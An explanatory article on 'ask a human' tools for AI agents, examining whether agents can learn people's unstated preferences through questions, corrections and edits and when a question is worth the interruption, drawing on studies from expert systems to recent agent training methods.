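# "Ask a human" tools and the gradual transfer of tacit preferences to AI agents

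## Agents that can put a question to a person

An ask-a-human tool lets an AI agent pause a task, send a question to a person, and continue with the answer. Developers give agents these tools so that they do not have to guess when they lack a fact or do not know what someone wants. Some developers also hope that an agent will ask often at first, store the answers, infer preferences the person never stated, and need less supervision with each round of work, as a new employee does. That hope rests on five separate claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

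### How an agent calls a tool

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The company's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent as working in a loop. It plans a step, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. For example, someone might ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to submit the receipts from a business trip. Claude transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and vendor, and files the expense through the company's system, which flags a hotel charge for exceeding a nightly cap. Claude does not know the cap, so it might pause and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive before trying again.

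The language model in such an agent mostly produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which gives the tool's name and inputs in a format that the surrounding program, which developers call the harness, can recognise. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads before it writes its next step. Agents use calculators, web searches and payment systems this way.

When an agent calls an ask-a-human tool, a person responds instead of a program. LangChain, a company whose software library many developers use to build agents, published an early one called "human". Its few lines of source code contain a description for the model to read (ask a person when stuck or unsure what to do next), an instruction that prints the model's question on the screen, and another that returns what the person types.

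In LangChain's demonstration, a user asks the agent for the surname of a friend called Eric. The model can call a calculator or the human tool. It writes that it does not know the surname and should ask a human, then calls the human tool with the input "What is Eric's surname?" The harness prints the question and waits, and the person types "Zhu". The harness adds that word to the model's text under the label "Observation", as it would add a sum from the calculator, and the model writes its final answer. Nothing in the example saves the surname after the run ends, so a second run would start without it.

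A second demonstration went less smoothly. The user wanted help attributing a quotation, and the agent sent the request back almost unchanged. The user typed a misspelt "vini vidi vici". The agent called the tool again only to state the corrected Latin, and the user replied "oh who said it". The agent then found Julius Caesar with a web search, which it could have done as soon as it had the quotation.

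*Human as Tool*, HumanLayer's documentation for a commercial "ask a human" tool, divides the work into three steps: create the request, pause the agent until the person responds, and pass the response back to the model. Pausing the agent takes some engineering because the person may take hours to respond. Developers who build on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can shut the process down and resume later from a saved session.

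Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) describes three ways the Claude Code team tried to have the agent ask users questions. The team first attached questions to the agent's plan, which confused the model. They then prompted the model to write questions in a fixed text format, which it did unreliably. They settled on a separate tool that offers the user multiple-choice options and blocks the agent's loop until the user answers.

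A question reaches a person only if the model writes a call to the tool, which depends on its training and instructions. Vercel's *Structured Questions*, a lesson for developers, warns that an agent with such a tool tends to guess instead of using it. Vercel's remedy is to add standing instructions that tell the agent to search first, then ask, then act. Researchers use much the same design. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when agents should seek clarification, uses a tool with one required field, the question. A simulated user supplies the details that the researchers removed from the task.

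Typewise's current customer service product lets AI agents put questions to a company's support staff. Suppose a customer asks for an education discount and nothing in the company's knowledge sources covers it. According to Typewise, the AI puts its question on a card in the support team's inbox. A staff member types an answer, and the AI uses it to write a reply to the customer in the company's usual tone. On chat, the customer sees one short waiting message but never the internal question. The staff member can also decline the request and tell the AI to do something else, or take over the conversation. Nobody gets a reminder about an unanswered question, and an email case stays on hold in the meantime.

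### What a person's reply can teach

Suppose the owner of an online kitchenware shop has an agent decide refund requests. The agent can read the order, pay the refund, refuse it, or ask her. She is the agent's principal, meaning the person it works for and whose preferences it should follow. Her written policy allows refunds on unused goods within thirty days. It doesn't cover a customer who writes from a hospital bed on day thirty-four, or a loyal customer who has sent back three pans in a year. Companies already sell agents for decisions like these. *Customer support automation meets human judgement* (Martin, 2025), which announced an ask-a-human feature for banks and fintech firms, gave approving large refunds as an example of a moment that benefits from a person's judgement.

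The owner can guide the agent through clarification, approval, correction or a handover of the case, and these differ in what they can teach.

A clarification is an answer that the agent asks for before acting because it does not know what the person wants. For example, the agent might ask whether a thirty-day period runs from the order or from the delivery. The answer may apply to every later request, but it fills only a gap that the agent has noticed.

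Approval is a yes or no to an action the agent has already chosen. If an agent proposes a £180 refund and the user approves it, the agent learns that the refund was acceptable, but not whether she would have preferred store credit or which feature of the case persuaded her. If she says no without giving a reason, the agent learns only that it shouldn't take that action. In Claude Code, the user can also approve and remember, which adds a permission rule so that matching actions skip the prompt next time. This widens the agent's authority, the set of actions it may take without asking, but the agent still doesn't learn why the user agreed.

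Software has to keep clarification and approval separate because the model receives them differently. According to *Human-in-the-loop*, LangChain's guide to its current library, a person can have up to four ways to answer a paused tool call: approve it, edit its inputs, reject it, or respond in place of the tool. LangChain reserves the last for ask-user tools because the model receives the response as a successful result. If an owner used it to refuse a refund, the model would receive her refusal as a successful result, which normally means the payment was completed.

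Correction is feedback after the agent has acted. For example, the owner looks through the day's refunds and writes that a scratched pan deserved half the money back, not all of it. Correction can catch mistakes that clarification misses, because an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask. It can also reveal preferences that people had not thought to mention. Participants in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) often left out details such as the brand of toothpaste they wanted until they saw the agent going against their preference. The drawback is that the agent may already have made the mistake. How much an agent can learn from a correction depends on its form. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts a bare thumbs-down with a rating that comes with a written reason, and with a direct edit, where the difference between the two versions is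 itself a training signal.

In a handover, the person does the job instead. For example, the owner writes to the customer herself and settles the matter. If the agent sees none of this, it learns at most that she wanted to handle the case. Even a full recording can mislead the agent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes an operator who takes control while a robot is washing a cup. The operator may be preventing a drop, moving the cup to a better position or finishing the wash, and each would teach the robot something different. The survey therefore recommends recording what triggered the takeover, what the robot proposed, what the operator did and how it turned out.

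These signals overlap in practice. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of people and agents, first classifies messages by whether they determine if, how or by whom an action is carried out. Messages that do, such as approvals and handovers, count as control. "Do not send that message" is control when it blocks a pending message, while a complaint that a draft is too informal is feedback.

People take over work from agents much less often than they give them information. *Atria Dawn* (2026) asked participants to recall the most consequential difficulty in each of their tasks. Across 588 tasks, adding context or clarifying requirements accounted for 35.2% of cases, diagnosing the problem or changing the method for 34.7%, and taking over the work for 0.7%. The figures rely on participants' memory and cover only one difficulty per task.

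Not all of the information agents request from people concerns preferences. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons Claude Code stops itself. In 35% of cases it stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, and in 13% to clarify a vague request. It stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results in another 21%, to ask for missing credentials or access in 12%, and to seek approval in 11%. Preferences are common in users' corrections and clarifications, though. *LiveAsset* (2026) classified 39.6% of 331 such messages from programming sessions as preferences and 16.6% as task specifications.

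### The work loop and what survives it

A work loop is one round of task, questions, action and feedback, after which the agent may keep something it learned for the next round. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built around such a loop. The agent first searches its memory for a relevant preference. If it finds none and the instruction is ambiguous, it asks the user. It then acts, receives any correction, and saves both answers and corrections to memory.

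They illustrate the loop with an invented user, Kate, who wants her favourite drink. On the first day the agent asks, learns that she likes Coke and stores the fact. On the second day it brings Coke again, but Kate is sleepy and tells it that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third day it brings tea, but she now prefers coffee. The agent asked only on the first day. On the other two days it had a stored preference that seemed to apply, so it didn't ask and Kate had to correct it.

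An agent can keep such lessons as text notes or as changes to the model's weights. Text notes sit in a file or database outside the model, and the harness copies the relevant ones into the model's input when a new task begins. The shop owner could open the file, read "waive the deadline for illness" and delete the line. Weights are the numbers inside the model that determine its output, and changing them takes further training. Harrison Chase (2026) notes in *Continual learning for AI agents* that developers could in theory train a small set of extra weights for each user, but in practice they mostly train for the agent as a whole. He says separate notes for each user or organisation are more common. He also counts the harness as a place where learning can happen, though developers usually change it for everyone at once. One shopkeeper's views on refunds will therefore most likely be stored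 as text.

### The argument for gradual transfer

The idea is older than language models. In *Learning Interface Agents*, Maes and Kozierok (1993) compared their software to a personal assistant who is not very useful at first, but learns the habits of the person and the organisation and gradually takes over tasks. One of their two prototypes sorted email. It stored each situation and the user's action. When a new message arrived, it found the most similar stored situations, used them to predict an action, and calculated its confidence in the prediction. It suggested the action if its confidence was above a "tell-me" threshold, and acted without asking if its confidence was above a higher "do-it" threshold.

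That program learned largely by watching. In *Introducing ambient agents*, Chase (2025), who works at LangChain, gives questions a larger role. He writes that an email assistant cannot know whether he wants to attend a particular conference, so it should ask, as a human assistant would. He expects agents to learn from this feedback over time and become better aligned with the people they serve.

Set out in full, the argument has five premises.

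1. **People can judge cases whose rule they cannot state.** The shop owner knows what to do about the customer in hospital, although she could not write a policy that covers every such case. Her judgement shows a tacit preference, one that appears in particular decisions but that she has not put into a rule. If she could write everything down in advance, the agent could simply read it.
2. **An agent can tell when it needs to ask.** It must pick out the refund requests on which its own guess might differ from her decision, and send her those.
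3. **Answers carry over to new cases.** What she decides about the hospital patient has to help with a customer whose flight was cancelled. Otherwise each answer settles one request and the agent learns nothing of use for the next.
4. **Questions can become rarer without errors becoming commoner.** The query rate, the share of decisions on which the agent asks her, falls from one work loop to the next, while the share of refunds she would have decided differently does not rise.
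5. **A record of few corrections justifies wider authority.** After some months in which she has hardly had to correct the agent, she has good reason to let it pay larger refunds on its own.

The conclusion is that the owner can gradually transfer her judgement about refunds to the agent and supervise it less as she does so. The first four premises concern what the agent knows and how well it decides. The fifth concerns permission, which does not follow from knowledge alone, since an agent might predict the owner's every decision and still have no right to spend her money. Maes and Kozierok separated the two in their design. The program calculated its own confidence, but the user set the confidence threshold for each kind of action and could set it higher for actions that were hard to reverse.

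## Preferences people hold but have not stated

The philosopher Michael Polanyi did much to develop the idea that people can judge cases by rules they cannot state. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he starts from the claim that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognize a familiar face among a million but usually cannot explain how.

An earlier article, Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962), uses cycling and swimming as examples. Polanyi argues that people can describe what they attend to, but are unsure or ignorant of what they rely on while attending to something else. A cyclist attends to the road and relies on hundreds of small movements. Similarly, the owner of the kitchenware shop thinks about the customer as she reads a refund request. The phrasing of the email and the order history may both sway her, but if someone asks for her reasons, she will give the ones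 she noticed.

Preferences are only partly like skills. A skill can be tested against something outside the person: a cyclist stays upright or falls, and a face that someone recognises is their friend's or a stranger's. A refund decision has no such test, because the owner's judgement is the standard. If she would pay a claim on Monday and refuse the same claim on Thursday, the agent can only ask her which decision she stands by. She may also have had no preference about the claim until she was asked, whereas a skill exists before anyone asks about it. Polanyi's claim therefore only partly supports the premise. It explains how someone could have a settled preference and be unable to state it, but it doesn't establish that a settled preference lies behind every judgement.

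### Four things the phrase can cover

"Tacit preference" can refer to at least four different things, and a question recovers something different from each.

Sometimes the owner could easily state a preference, but nobody has asked. For example, she may never refund the original postage but have left this out of her policy because it didn't occur to her to include it. One question would reveal the whole preference. An agent could try to guess such preferences instead, but guessing works poorly so far. *Edit Recommendation* (2026) tested whether language models could use the conversation so far to predict the next change that real users requested in a document or piece of code. With five guesses each, the models matched the actual request between 10% and 47% of the time, though some requests were inherently hard to predict from the conversation.

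Other preferences show only when she judges a particular case. She would refund the customer in hospital on day thirty-four, but she hesitates over the loyal customer who has returned three pans. If asked for her rule, she might say that she is generous in real hardship and firm with people who take advantage. That is true, but the agent still can't tell from it which customers are taking advantage. The agent can ask about one customer and learn her verdict on that customer, but it has to infer how she would judge the others, and several rules may fit the verdicts she has given.

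An agent may ask about a preference that the person has not formed yet. Suppose the shop has just begun to stock carbon steel pans, and a customer asks for a refund on one that rusted within a week. The owner doesn't know whether the rust means the pan was faulty or someone left it wet, so she has no view yet on the refund. The agent's question may prompt her to form one, but the agent would be wrong to record her answer as a preference she had held all along.

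The fourth possibility is a standard that belongs to the organisation. Suppose the shop now has four staff, who over the years have got into the habit of replacing chipped enamel pots without asking for a photograph. Nobody decided this, and the owner may not know about it. If the agent asks her, it learns her own preference, which may differ from what the staff do. To find the shop's practice, it would have to ask several people or read past decisions.

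*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction in its study of how clinicians edit medical notes drafted by a language model. It separates global edits, which reflect what clinicians in general want from a note, from personal edits, which reflect individual preferences such as a taste for bullet points. Personal edits can change substance as well as style. For example, how confidently a note states a diagnosis alters the medical content but can still be a matter of personal practice. An organisation's standard can also differ from what most of its members prefer, since a shop can have a rule that all its staff dislike.

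All four can produce the same reply, "yes, refund her". An agent that saves only the reply has no record of whether it came from a rule the owner has always followed or an opinion she had just formed.

### Asking experts for their rules

Computer scientists have tried before to move human judgement into a program by interviewing people. In the 1970s and 1980s they built expert systems, programs that applied specialists' knowledge, often written as if-then rules. One of the best known, MYCIN, gave advice on infectious diseases. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book on the project, reproduces a session in which a user adds a rule: if the organism is an anaerobic gram-negative rod that came from the blood and probably entered through the gut, then it is probably a *Bacteroides*. The program prompts for a certainty from one to ten, and the user types nine.

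Experts could state rules like this one, but getting a whole set right was slow. A knowledge engineer, who knew much less about medicine than the expert, had to put the expert's knowledge into a form the program could use. The hardest step was the first, helping the expert settle on the basic concepts. Experts also struggled to put a number on their certainty, and some wanted to see similar rules before choosing a number.

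After that, the expert proposed a rule, and the engineer entered it and reran old cases. If the old cases still came out right, the expert tried new ones until something went wrong, and then they started again. Buchanan and Shortliffe counted the time this took among the key problems in building an expert system. Tom Gruber, a computer scientist who worked on the problem for his doctorate, writes on his website's *Knowledge Acquisition* page that this bottleneck was the main reason such systems never became ubiquitous.

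According to the MYCIN record, experts could state usable rules, but nobody could tell which rules were missing or wrong until the program was run on a case. This is a narrower finding than the one people often cite this history to prove, that experts cannot say what they know. The team also built TEIRESIAS, a program that helped experts correct MYCIN's rules while working through a particular case, and concluded that a specific case effectively focused an expert's attention. The evidence is thin, though, because the specialists working with the team never used the full program routinely.

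Language models have removed part of the bottleneck, because the shop owner can write her policy in ordinary English and nobody has to translate it into code, but she still has to think of the rules. *Teach Your Agents What You Know (Part 1)* (kevins981, 2025), a blog post introducing its author's software, criticizes written instructions for requiring experts to list their knowledge in advance, when people normally apply it in response to a situation. The post proposes that the agent read the company's documents, look for gaps and contradictions, and ask the expert about those. It admits that nobody has a clear way to measure whether an agent's questions are good.

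### Asking about cases

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of written descriptions and questions as ways to learn people's preferences. Each of the 388 participants worked on one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept as valid. Some wrote a short paragraph describing their preferences. Others spent five minutes with GPT-4, which invented borderline cases for them to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended ones. Everyone then judged new cases. GPT-4 predicted those judgements from the paragraph or the conversation, and was scored on the probability it gave to the participant's actual answer.

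Conversations were a better basis for predicting people's preferences than the paragraphs they wrote themselves in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when the measure also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better than the written paragraph on every subject, though the sample for the stolen bread question was too small to rule out chance. Participants generally found the conversations no more demanding than writing.

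The email address results are the most relevant to the shop owner. Written paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information. The researchers say this could be noise, but they also found people whose rules contradicted their judgements. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. The participant had left a preference about university addresses out of the rule, which would have rejected all of them. Asking about invented borderline cases was the only kind of questioning that clearly improved on no information for this subject. The study is three years old and current models would probably ask better questions, but a written rule that contradicts the person's judgements would mislead a newer model too.

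Agents can sometimes learn more from general questions than from asking about cases. For the online articles, open-ended questions beat two methods in which participants labelled existing articles. An interest in distance running tells the model about hundreds of articles, whereas a verdict on one article may reveal little about the next. General questions work well when people know their own reasons, while cases help when their stated reasons leave something out. People usually can't tell in advance which situation they are in, so a refund agent could reasonably ask both what to decide for this customer and what would have changed that decision.

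### Learning from what people change

An agent can also learn a user's preferences without asking, from the edits the user makes to its drafts. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this. The agent writes a summary or an email, and the user edits it. If the edit is more than trivial, the language model writes a short description of the preference that best explains it, such as "bullet points, brief". The agent stores that description with a numerical representation of the source text. For the next task, it finds the most similar earlier texts, merges the preferences stored with them, and writes accordingly.

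The experiment measured the user's effort by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of tokens (words or pieces of words) that turns the draft into the edited version. The agent aimed to minimise the total over 200 rounds. Compared with an agent that learned nothing, the best versions of the learning agent cut the total by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. The stored context mattered because the simulated user wanted different styles for different kinds of document. Two methods that learned a single preference for everything did worse on summaries than no learning, with total edit distances of about 65,000 and 58,000, compared with 48,000.

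Those are large gains, but the user was GPT-4, following written instructions such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". The study also had three people edit drafts, again following a preference the researchers had given them. It therefore shows that a model can infer a preference from edits if the preference can be put into words, but it provides little evidence about preferences that nobody can state.

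Later work suggests that the method is harder to use than it first looked. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) compared several ways of training a model on edits and found that none was always best, though a simple combination gave the best results in two domains. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tried a simplified version of the approach with 30 people, who each revised ten summaries for either children or busy managers. Drafts improved significantly from the first round to the last in only one condition, where the model kept a running list of inferred preferences. That condition had eight participants, and all of them seem to have completed the task by deleting sentences, so Gröner and Chiou hesitate to credit the method. The model correctly noted in its lists that "the user shortened the summary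 significantly", but it recorded no lengths, and its later summaries were no shorter.

Edits can also reflect what a person knows rather than what they want. Suppose the agent proposes to refund half the price of a scratched pan, and the owner changes this to the full price because the customer rang that morning to say the handle had also come loose. The agent sees only the change, and may conclude that the owner is generous about scratches. Such edits are common. In 30,000 patient encounters recorded by a commercial note-writing product, Jeong and colleagues estimate that more than 45% of the notes clinicians edited contained at least one change that the model's input did not support. The clinician might have added something from an unrecorded conversation.

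Training a model on such edits can teach it to invent facts. Jeong and colleagues tested this on hospital records, using edits that a language model simulated with guidance from the summaries clinicians actually wrote. A model trained on the raw edits moved closer to the clinicians' summaries, but it also produced more unsupported medical claims. When the researchers first removed the unsupported and personal edits, the model kept much of the improvement and stayed largely faithful to the records. An agent with an ask-a-human tool can also ask the owner why she changed the amount.

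### When the person has no preference yet

Most of these methods assume that the user already has a preference and that the agent needs to elicit it. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that people often lack the knowledge to have formed one. For example, a first-time buyer of hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, cannot say what depth they want. An agent that only asks questions, even good ones, cannot elicit a preference that the buyer has not formed.

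The paper's model of such a user borrows three categories from economics. People can state a preference about a *search* feature, such as size, as soon as someone asks. They need to see examples before they can state one about an *experience* feature, and they need an explanation for a *credence* feature, such as the choice between two similar fabrics. *F* is the set of all product features, and *S<sub>t</sub>* is the subset on which the user has formed a preference by turn *t*. *S<sub>t</sub>* begins small and grows only when the agent raises a feature in a way that suits its category, whereas earlier work in effect assumed that *S<sub>t</sub>* equals *F* from the start.

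In a check of the categories, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, they could answer a question, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant needed examples or an explanation at least once. Participants went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. Apart from gender, no feature fell into the same category for everybody, so an agent can't work from a fixed list of what people can answer.

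They then tested five language models as shopping assistants for simulated users, in catalogues of clothes, films and books. Each user had a hidden target item, taken from a real person's history. After up to five turns of conversation, the assistant recommended five items and the user chose one based on the preferences they had by then. No model led users to the target more than 56% of the time in any catalogue. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received every preference at the start and 27.6% when it had to work them out in conversation. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% with users who could answer any question and 27.7% with users who also needed examples and explanations. Newer models have since replaced all five and may do better.

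The models asked many questions and showed some products, but they did not volunteer explanations. When they showed a product, they often described only the features the user had already mentioned. Replacing those descriptions with complete ones from the catalogue raised the success rate of GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model, from 36% to 46%.

In one of GPT-5.2's shopping runs, under a looser limit of ten turns, the simulated shopper wanted a simple A-line dress with no hood and no pockets. GPT-5.2 asked her eight numbered questions, many with several parts, before it had looked at the catalogue. She said the dress was for everyday wear and should be plain black, but she had no view on length or sleeves, didn't know her budget, and asked what the fabric options meant. GPT-5.2 explained them, and she chose cotton. It kept asking questions, and checked more than once that "no pockets" really meant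 no pockets, until it reached its limit of 20 questions.

It then searched the catalogue for the first time and showed her six dresses. The questions had already added three preferences to the ones she started with, and the explanation had added one. The six dresses added six more, including a price limit of $40 and a gathered waist. She should have been able to give one of the six, the neckline, at the first question, but a simulation error lost it. She said of one stretchy dress that she had "just realized that matters". GPT-5.2 searched again and found the target, a black cotton dress with a frilled collar, on the last turn.

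The experiment does not show that the assistants helped anyone construct a preference. Each simulated shopper's preferences came from the hidden item, so every feature had a right answer before the conversation began, which examples and explanations could reveal but not change. The model also assumes that people never revise a preference once they have formed it, an acknowledged simplification. In the sweater study, a preference counted as formed if the participant wrote anything at all, and nobody checked whether they still held it later.

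The study suggests that "Do you refund rust?" is a poor question to ask about the rusted pan. The agent would do better to explain that carbon steel rusts if left wet and that scrubbing and re-oiling usually restores it, then show the shop owner two or three such complaints. But her case has no hidden item. If the agent had begun with the customer's disappointment instead of the care instructions, she might have settled on a different policy, and she would have had no earlier preference to compare it with.

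## When a question is worth the interruption

Whenever the agent asks a question, the shop owner has to stop what she is doing, read the case and type an answer while the customer waits. An agent that asked about every refund would rarely get one wrong, but she would still be deciding all the refunds herself. The argument's second premise is that an agent can pick out the cases where her answer is worth the interruption. To do that, it needs a way to weigh asking against guessing, and a fair idea of how likely its guess is to be right.

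### The value of one question

Suppose the agent's best guess about what she would decide is right with probability *p*. A wrong decision costs her *L*, and a question costs her *c*. If the agent acts on its guess, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so guessing costs her (1 − *p*)*L* on average. If it asks, she pays *c* and gets the decision she wanted. The agent should therefore ask when

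(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*.

Suppose a wrong refund costs the user $40 and answering a question takes $3 worth of her time. If *p* is the probability that the agent's guess is right, guessing costs her 40(1 − *p*) dollars on average, so the agent should ask when *p* is below 0.925. At 90% confidence, guessing costs $4 on average and the agent should ask, while at 95% it costs $2 and the agent should go ahead. The threshold is lower when a mistake costs less, so if a wrong refund cost only $4, the agent should ask only when *p* is below 0.25.

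That calculation treats the answer as useful once. But what she decides about the customer in hospital may also settle later cases. Suppose *N* similar requests are still to come and her answer fits a share *g* of them. Without the answer, the agent would repeat its wrong guess in each case the answer fits, so a mistaken guess costs *L* now and *L* again another *gN* times. The agent should ask when

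(1 − *p*)*L*(1 + *gN*) > *c*.

If 20 more requests are to come and her answer fits half of them, a mistaken guess costs $440 in total, so the agent should ask whenever *p* is below about 0.993, even if it is 99% sure. Questions are therefore worth most early on, when the most cases are still to come. In the shop's last week of trading, the same question would be worth only what it saved on that one refund.

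Both formulas assume that her answers are right. If she is in a hurry and gives the wrong answer one time in twenty, the threshold for a single refund falls from 0.925 to 0.875, because asking no longer removes the risk of a mistake. If the agent reuses a wrong answer, it also repeats the mistake ten more times.

The larger formula also assumes that nobody would otherwise correct the mistake. If the owner reviews the refunds every evening and corrects any mistakes, the agent learns the same lesson after one bad refund. The later cases then drop out of the calculation, and the threshold returns to roughly 0.925. So the case for asking often at first is strongest where nobody checks the agent's work.

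The hardest number to supply is *p*. An agent that is 95% sure of its guesses but right only 80% of the time will ask too rarely even if it follows the rule perfectly, because it will go ahead with guesses that cost $8 on average to save her $3.

### Two designs from the 1990s

Programmers built thresholds like these into software long before language models. The email program that Maes and Kozierok built checked its confidence against the user's "tell-me" and "do-it" thresholds. It calculated that confidence from the *k* most similar situations in its memory, where *k* might be five:

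confidence = [1 − (*d*<sub>same</sub>/*n*<sub>same</sub>) ÷ (*d*<sub>other</sub>/*n*<sub>other</sub>)] × (*n*<sub>close</sub>/*k*)

Here *d*<sub>same</sub> is the distance to the nearest situation in which the user took the predicted action, and *n*<sub>same</sub> is the number of close situations in which she took it. The "other" terms are the same measurements for situations in which she did something else, and *n*<sub>close</sub> is the total number of close situations. If four close situations agree with the prediction, the nearest at a distance of 0.2, and one disagrees at 0.5, the confidence is 0.9. With only one of each kind, at those same distances, it would be 0.24.

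This confidence figure measures how consistently the user has behaved in similar situations, which isn't quite the probability that the program is right. It also doesn't include the cost of a mistake (*L*) or of an interruption (*c*). The user in effect supplied both when she chose the thresholds. If the confidence were accurate, someone who set the "do-it" threshold at 0.9 for a $40 mistake would be treating an interruption as a $4 cost.

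Below the "tell-me" threshold, where the program had the least to go on, it stayed silent, let the user handle the message and recorded what she did. That works when the program can observe a user handling her own email, but a refund agent has nobody to observe because the owner has handed the work over. Brandeis' *Agents*, university lecture notes on a 1994 article by Maes, lists four ways for such agents to become competent: observing the user, receiving feedback, receiving explicit instructions and asking other agents. The list does not include asking the user an open question.

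Learning by watching was also slow. *Collaborative Interface Agents* describes a user called Calvin whose agent needed about 40 examples before it could consistently offer him suggestions, even though his "tell-me" threshold was only 0.1.

Horvitz (1999) made asking a separate option in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. The paper describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email a person had just opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to see their calendar or schedule a meeting. It could then go ahead, ask the person, or do nothing. Each option has a value from zero to one that depends on whether the person wants the service. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the method.

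| | Person wants the calendar | Person does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.25 | 1 |

If *p* is now the probability that the person wants the calendar, opening it is worth *p* on average, asking is worth 0.6 + 0.25*p*, and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.75*p*. Doing nothing is best when *p* is below 0.4, asking is best between 0.4 and 0.8, and opening the calendar is best above 0.8. The program can compare its estimate with these two thresholds instead of repeating the calculation for every message.

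The values can change with the situation. If the person is concentrating, an unwanted question might be worth 0.4 instead of 0.6. If nothing else changes, the range in which the program should ask shrinks to between 0.5 and about 0.73. The program then stays silent more often, but it also opens the calendar on weaker evidence, because an unwanted question is now worse.

Horvitz also recorded how long people spent on a message before opening their calendar. They took longer with longer messages, so he had LookOut delay its offers to match. If nobody answered its question, LookOut made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. When it could not identify a particular day, it opened the calendar at the most likely week, which helped the person without asking a question or guessing the exact day. A refund agent could likewise save its questions for the end of the morning, and it could accept a return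 straight away while leaving the amount open.

LookOut had an easier problem than the refund agent, though. It had to estimate the probability of only one goal, and its developers had trained it on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the calendar. The refund agent has no comparable set of examples covering the owner's possible preferences. LookOut could also do nothing without causing harm, whereas a customer who gets no reply about a refund has in practice been refused.

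People also differ in how much they mind being asked. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) treats this as a preference in its own right. It uses simulated users with 31 settings for how an agent should behave, including how often it should seek confirmation. The users never stated their setting, so agents had to infer it from the way they wrote. Agents that took these preferences into account scored 7.6% higher on user experience, averaged over four models. Other language models did the scoring, and their ratings matched people's only moderately well. Still, the result suggests that *c* is something else an agent has to learn about its principal.

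### How a language model learns to ask

A language model asks a question when its training has made asking likelier than any other next step. It does not calculate (1 − *p*)*L* first. Training therefore sets the threshold for asking, often without anyone choosing it.

Telling a model to ask when in doubt is not enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given only such an instruction either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

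Patel, Puig and colleagues (2025) show in *ADAPT* how training can change this. They built a text-based simulation of a kitchen, where an agent prepares breakfast for one of 16 invented users. Each user has about 14 preferences, such as non-dairy milk or cereal in the bowl before the milk, and five or six apply to any one breakfast. A language model plays the user and answers the agent's questions. The agent's score is the share of applicable preferences that its breakfast satisfies.

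Their training method, Reflection-DPO, uses two copies of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, a "teacher" that can read the user's preferences and a "student" that cannot. The student makes a breakfast, and at each step the researchers record what the teacher would have done instead. Suppose the student serves plain cereal and the teacher would have added almonds. Nothing the student has seen mentions almonds, so it could copy the teacher only by guessing.

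The method therefore shows the student both actions and has it write a question that might have helped, perhaps one about toppings. Models tend to produce a question whenever they are told to, so the researchers filter them. They calculate how much the question raises the probability that the student gives to the teacher's action:

Δ = *P*(teacher's action | question, history) − *P*(teacher's action | history)

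If the increase is large enough, the question becomes the correct next step in the training data. If not, the teacher's action becomes the correct step, provided the student already gave it a fairly high probability. If neither condition is met, the researchers discard the example. They then use direct preference optimisation (the DPO in the name) to train the student to prefer the chosen step to the one it originally took. About 37% of the training examples were questions.

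The results below are for users whom the student had not met in training.

| Version of the model | Questions per breakfast | Preferences satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 28.6% |
| Untrained | 2.3 | 34.3% |
| Trained on the teacher's actions alone | 0.9 | 16.5% |
| Reflection-DPO | 9.5 | 42.9% |
| Asks before every action | 22.4 | 50.8% |
| Teacher, which can read the preferences | 0 | 65.5% |

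The student trained only to copy the teacher's actions did worse than a model that never asked anything. The teacher never had to ask, so the student learned to act as if it already knew the user's tastes. Any company that trains an agent on recordings of experienced staff runs the same risk, because they also rarely need to ask. Training the model on its own most successful breakfasts did not help either. That version asked 2.0 questions and satisfied 33.5% of preferences.

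Reflection-DPO erred in the other direction, asking four or five more questions than there were preferences to discover, because nothing in the training penalised questions. Satisfaction rose by about 1.2 percentage points per extra question from the untrained model to Reflection-DPO, but by only about 0.6 from there to the version that always asked. Some of that version's questions were unnecessary, such as whether the stove was on medium heat, which it could have checked itself. Whether ten questions about breakfast are too many depends on *c*, which these results don't measure because a simulated user never loses patience.

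*ColorAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a phone agent from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the manufacturer OPPO that learned to ask questions from labelled examples. Each screenshot from a phone task was made into two training examples. The first contained no earlier questions and answers, and the correct action was to ask a question if the situation called for one, or otherwise to take an ordinary action such as a tap. The second included the question and the user's answer, and the correct action was always an ordinary one. Mixing the two taught the agent when to ask and how to use the reply. The second lesson matters because an agent that has learned only to ask may ask again when it already has the answer.

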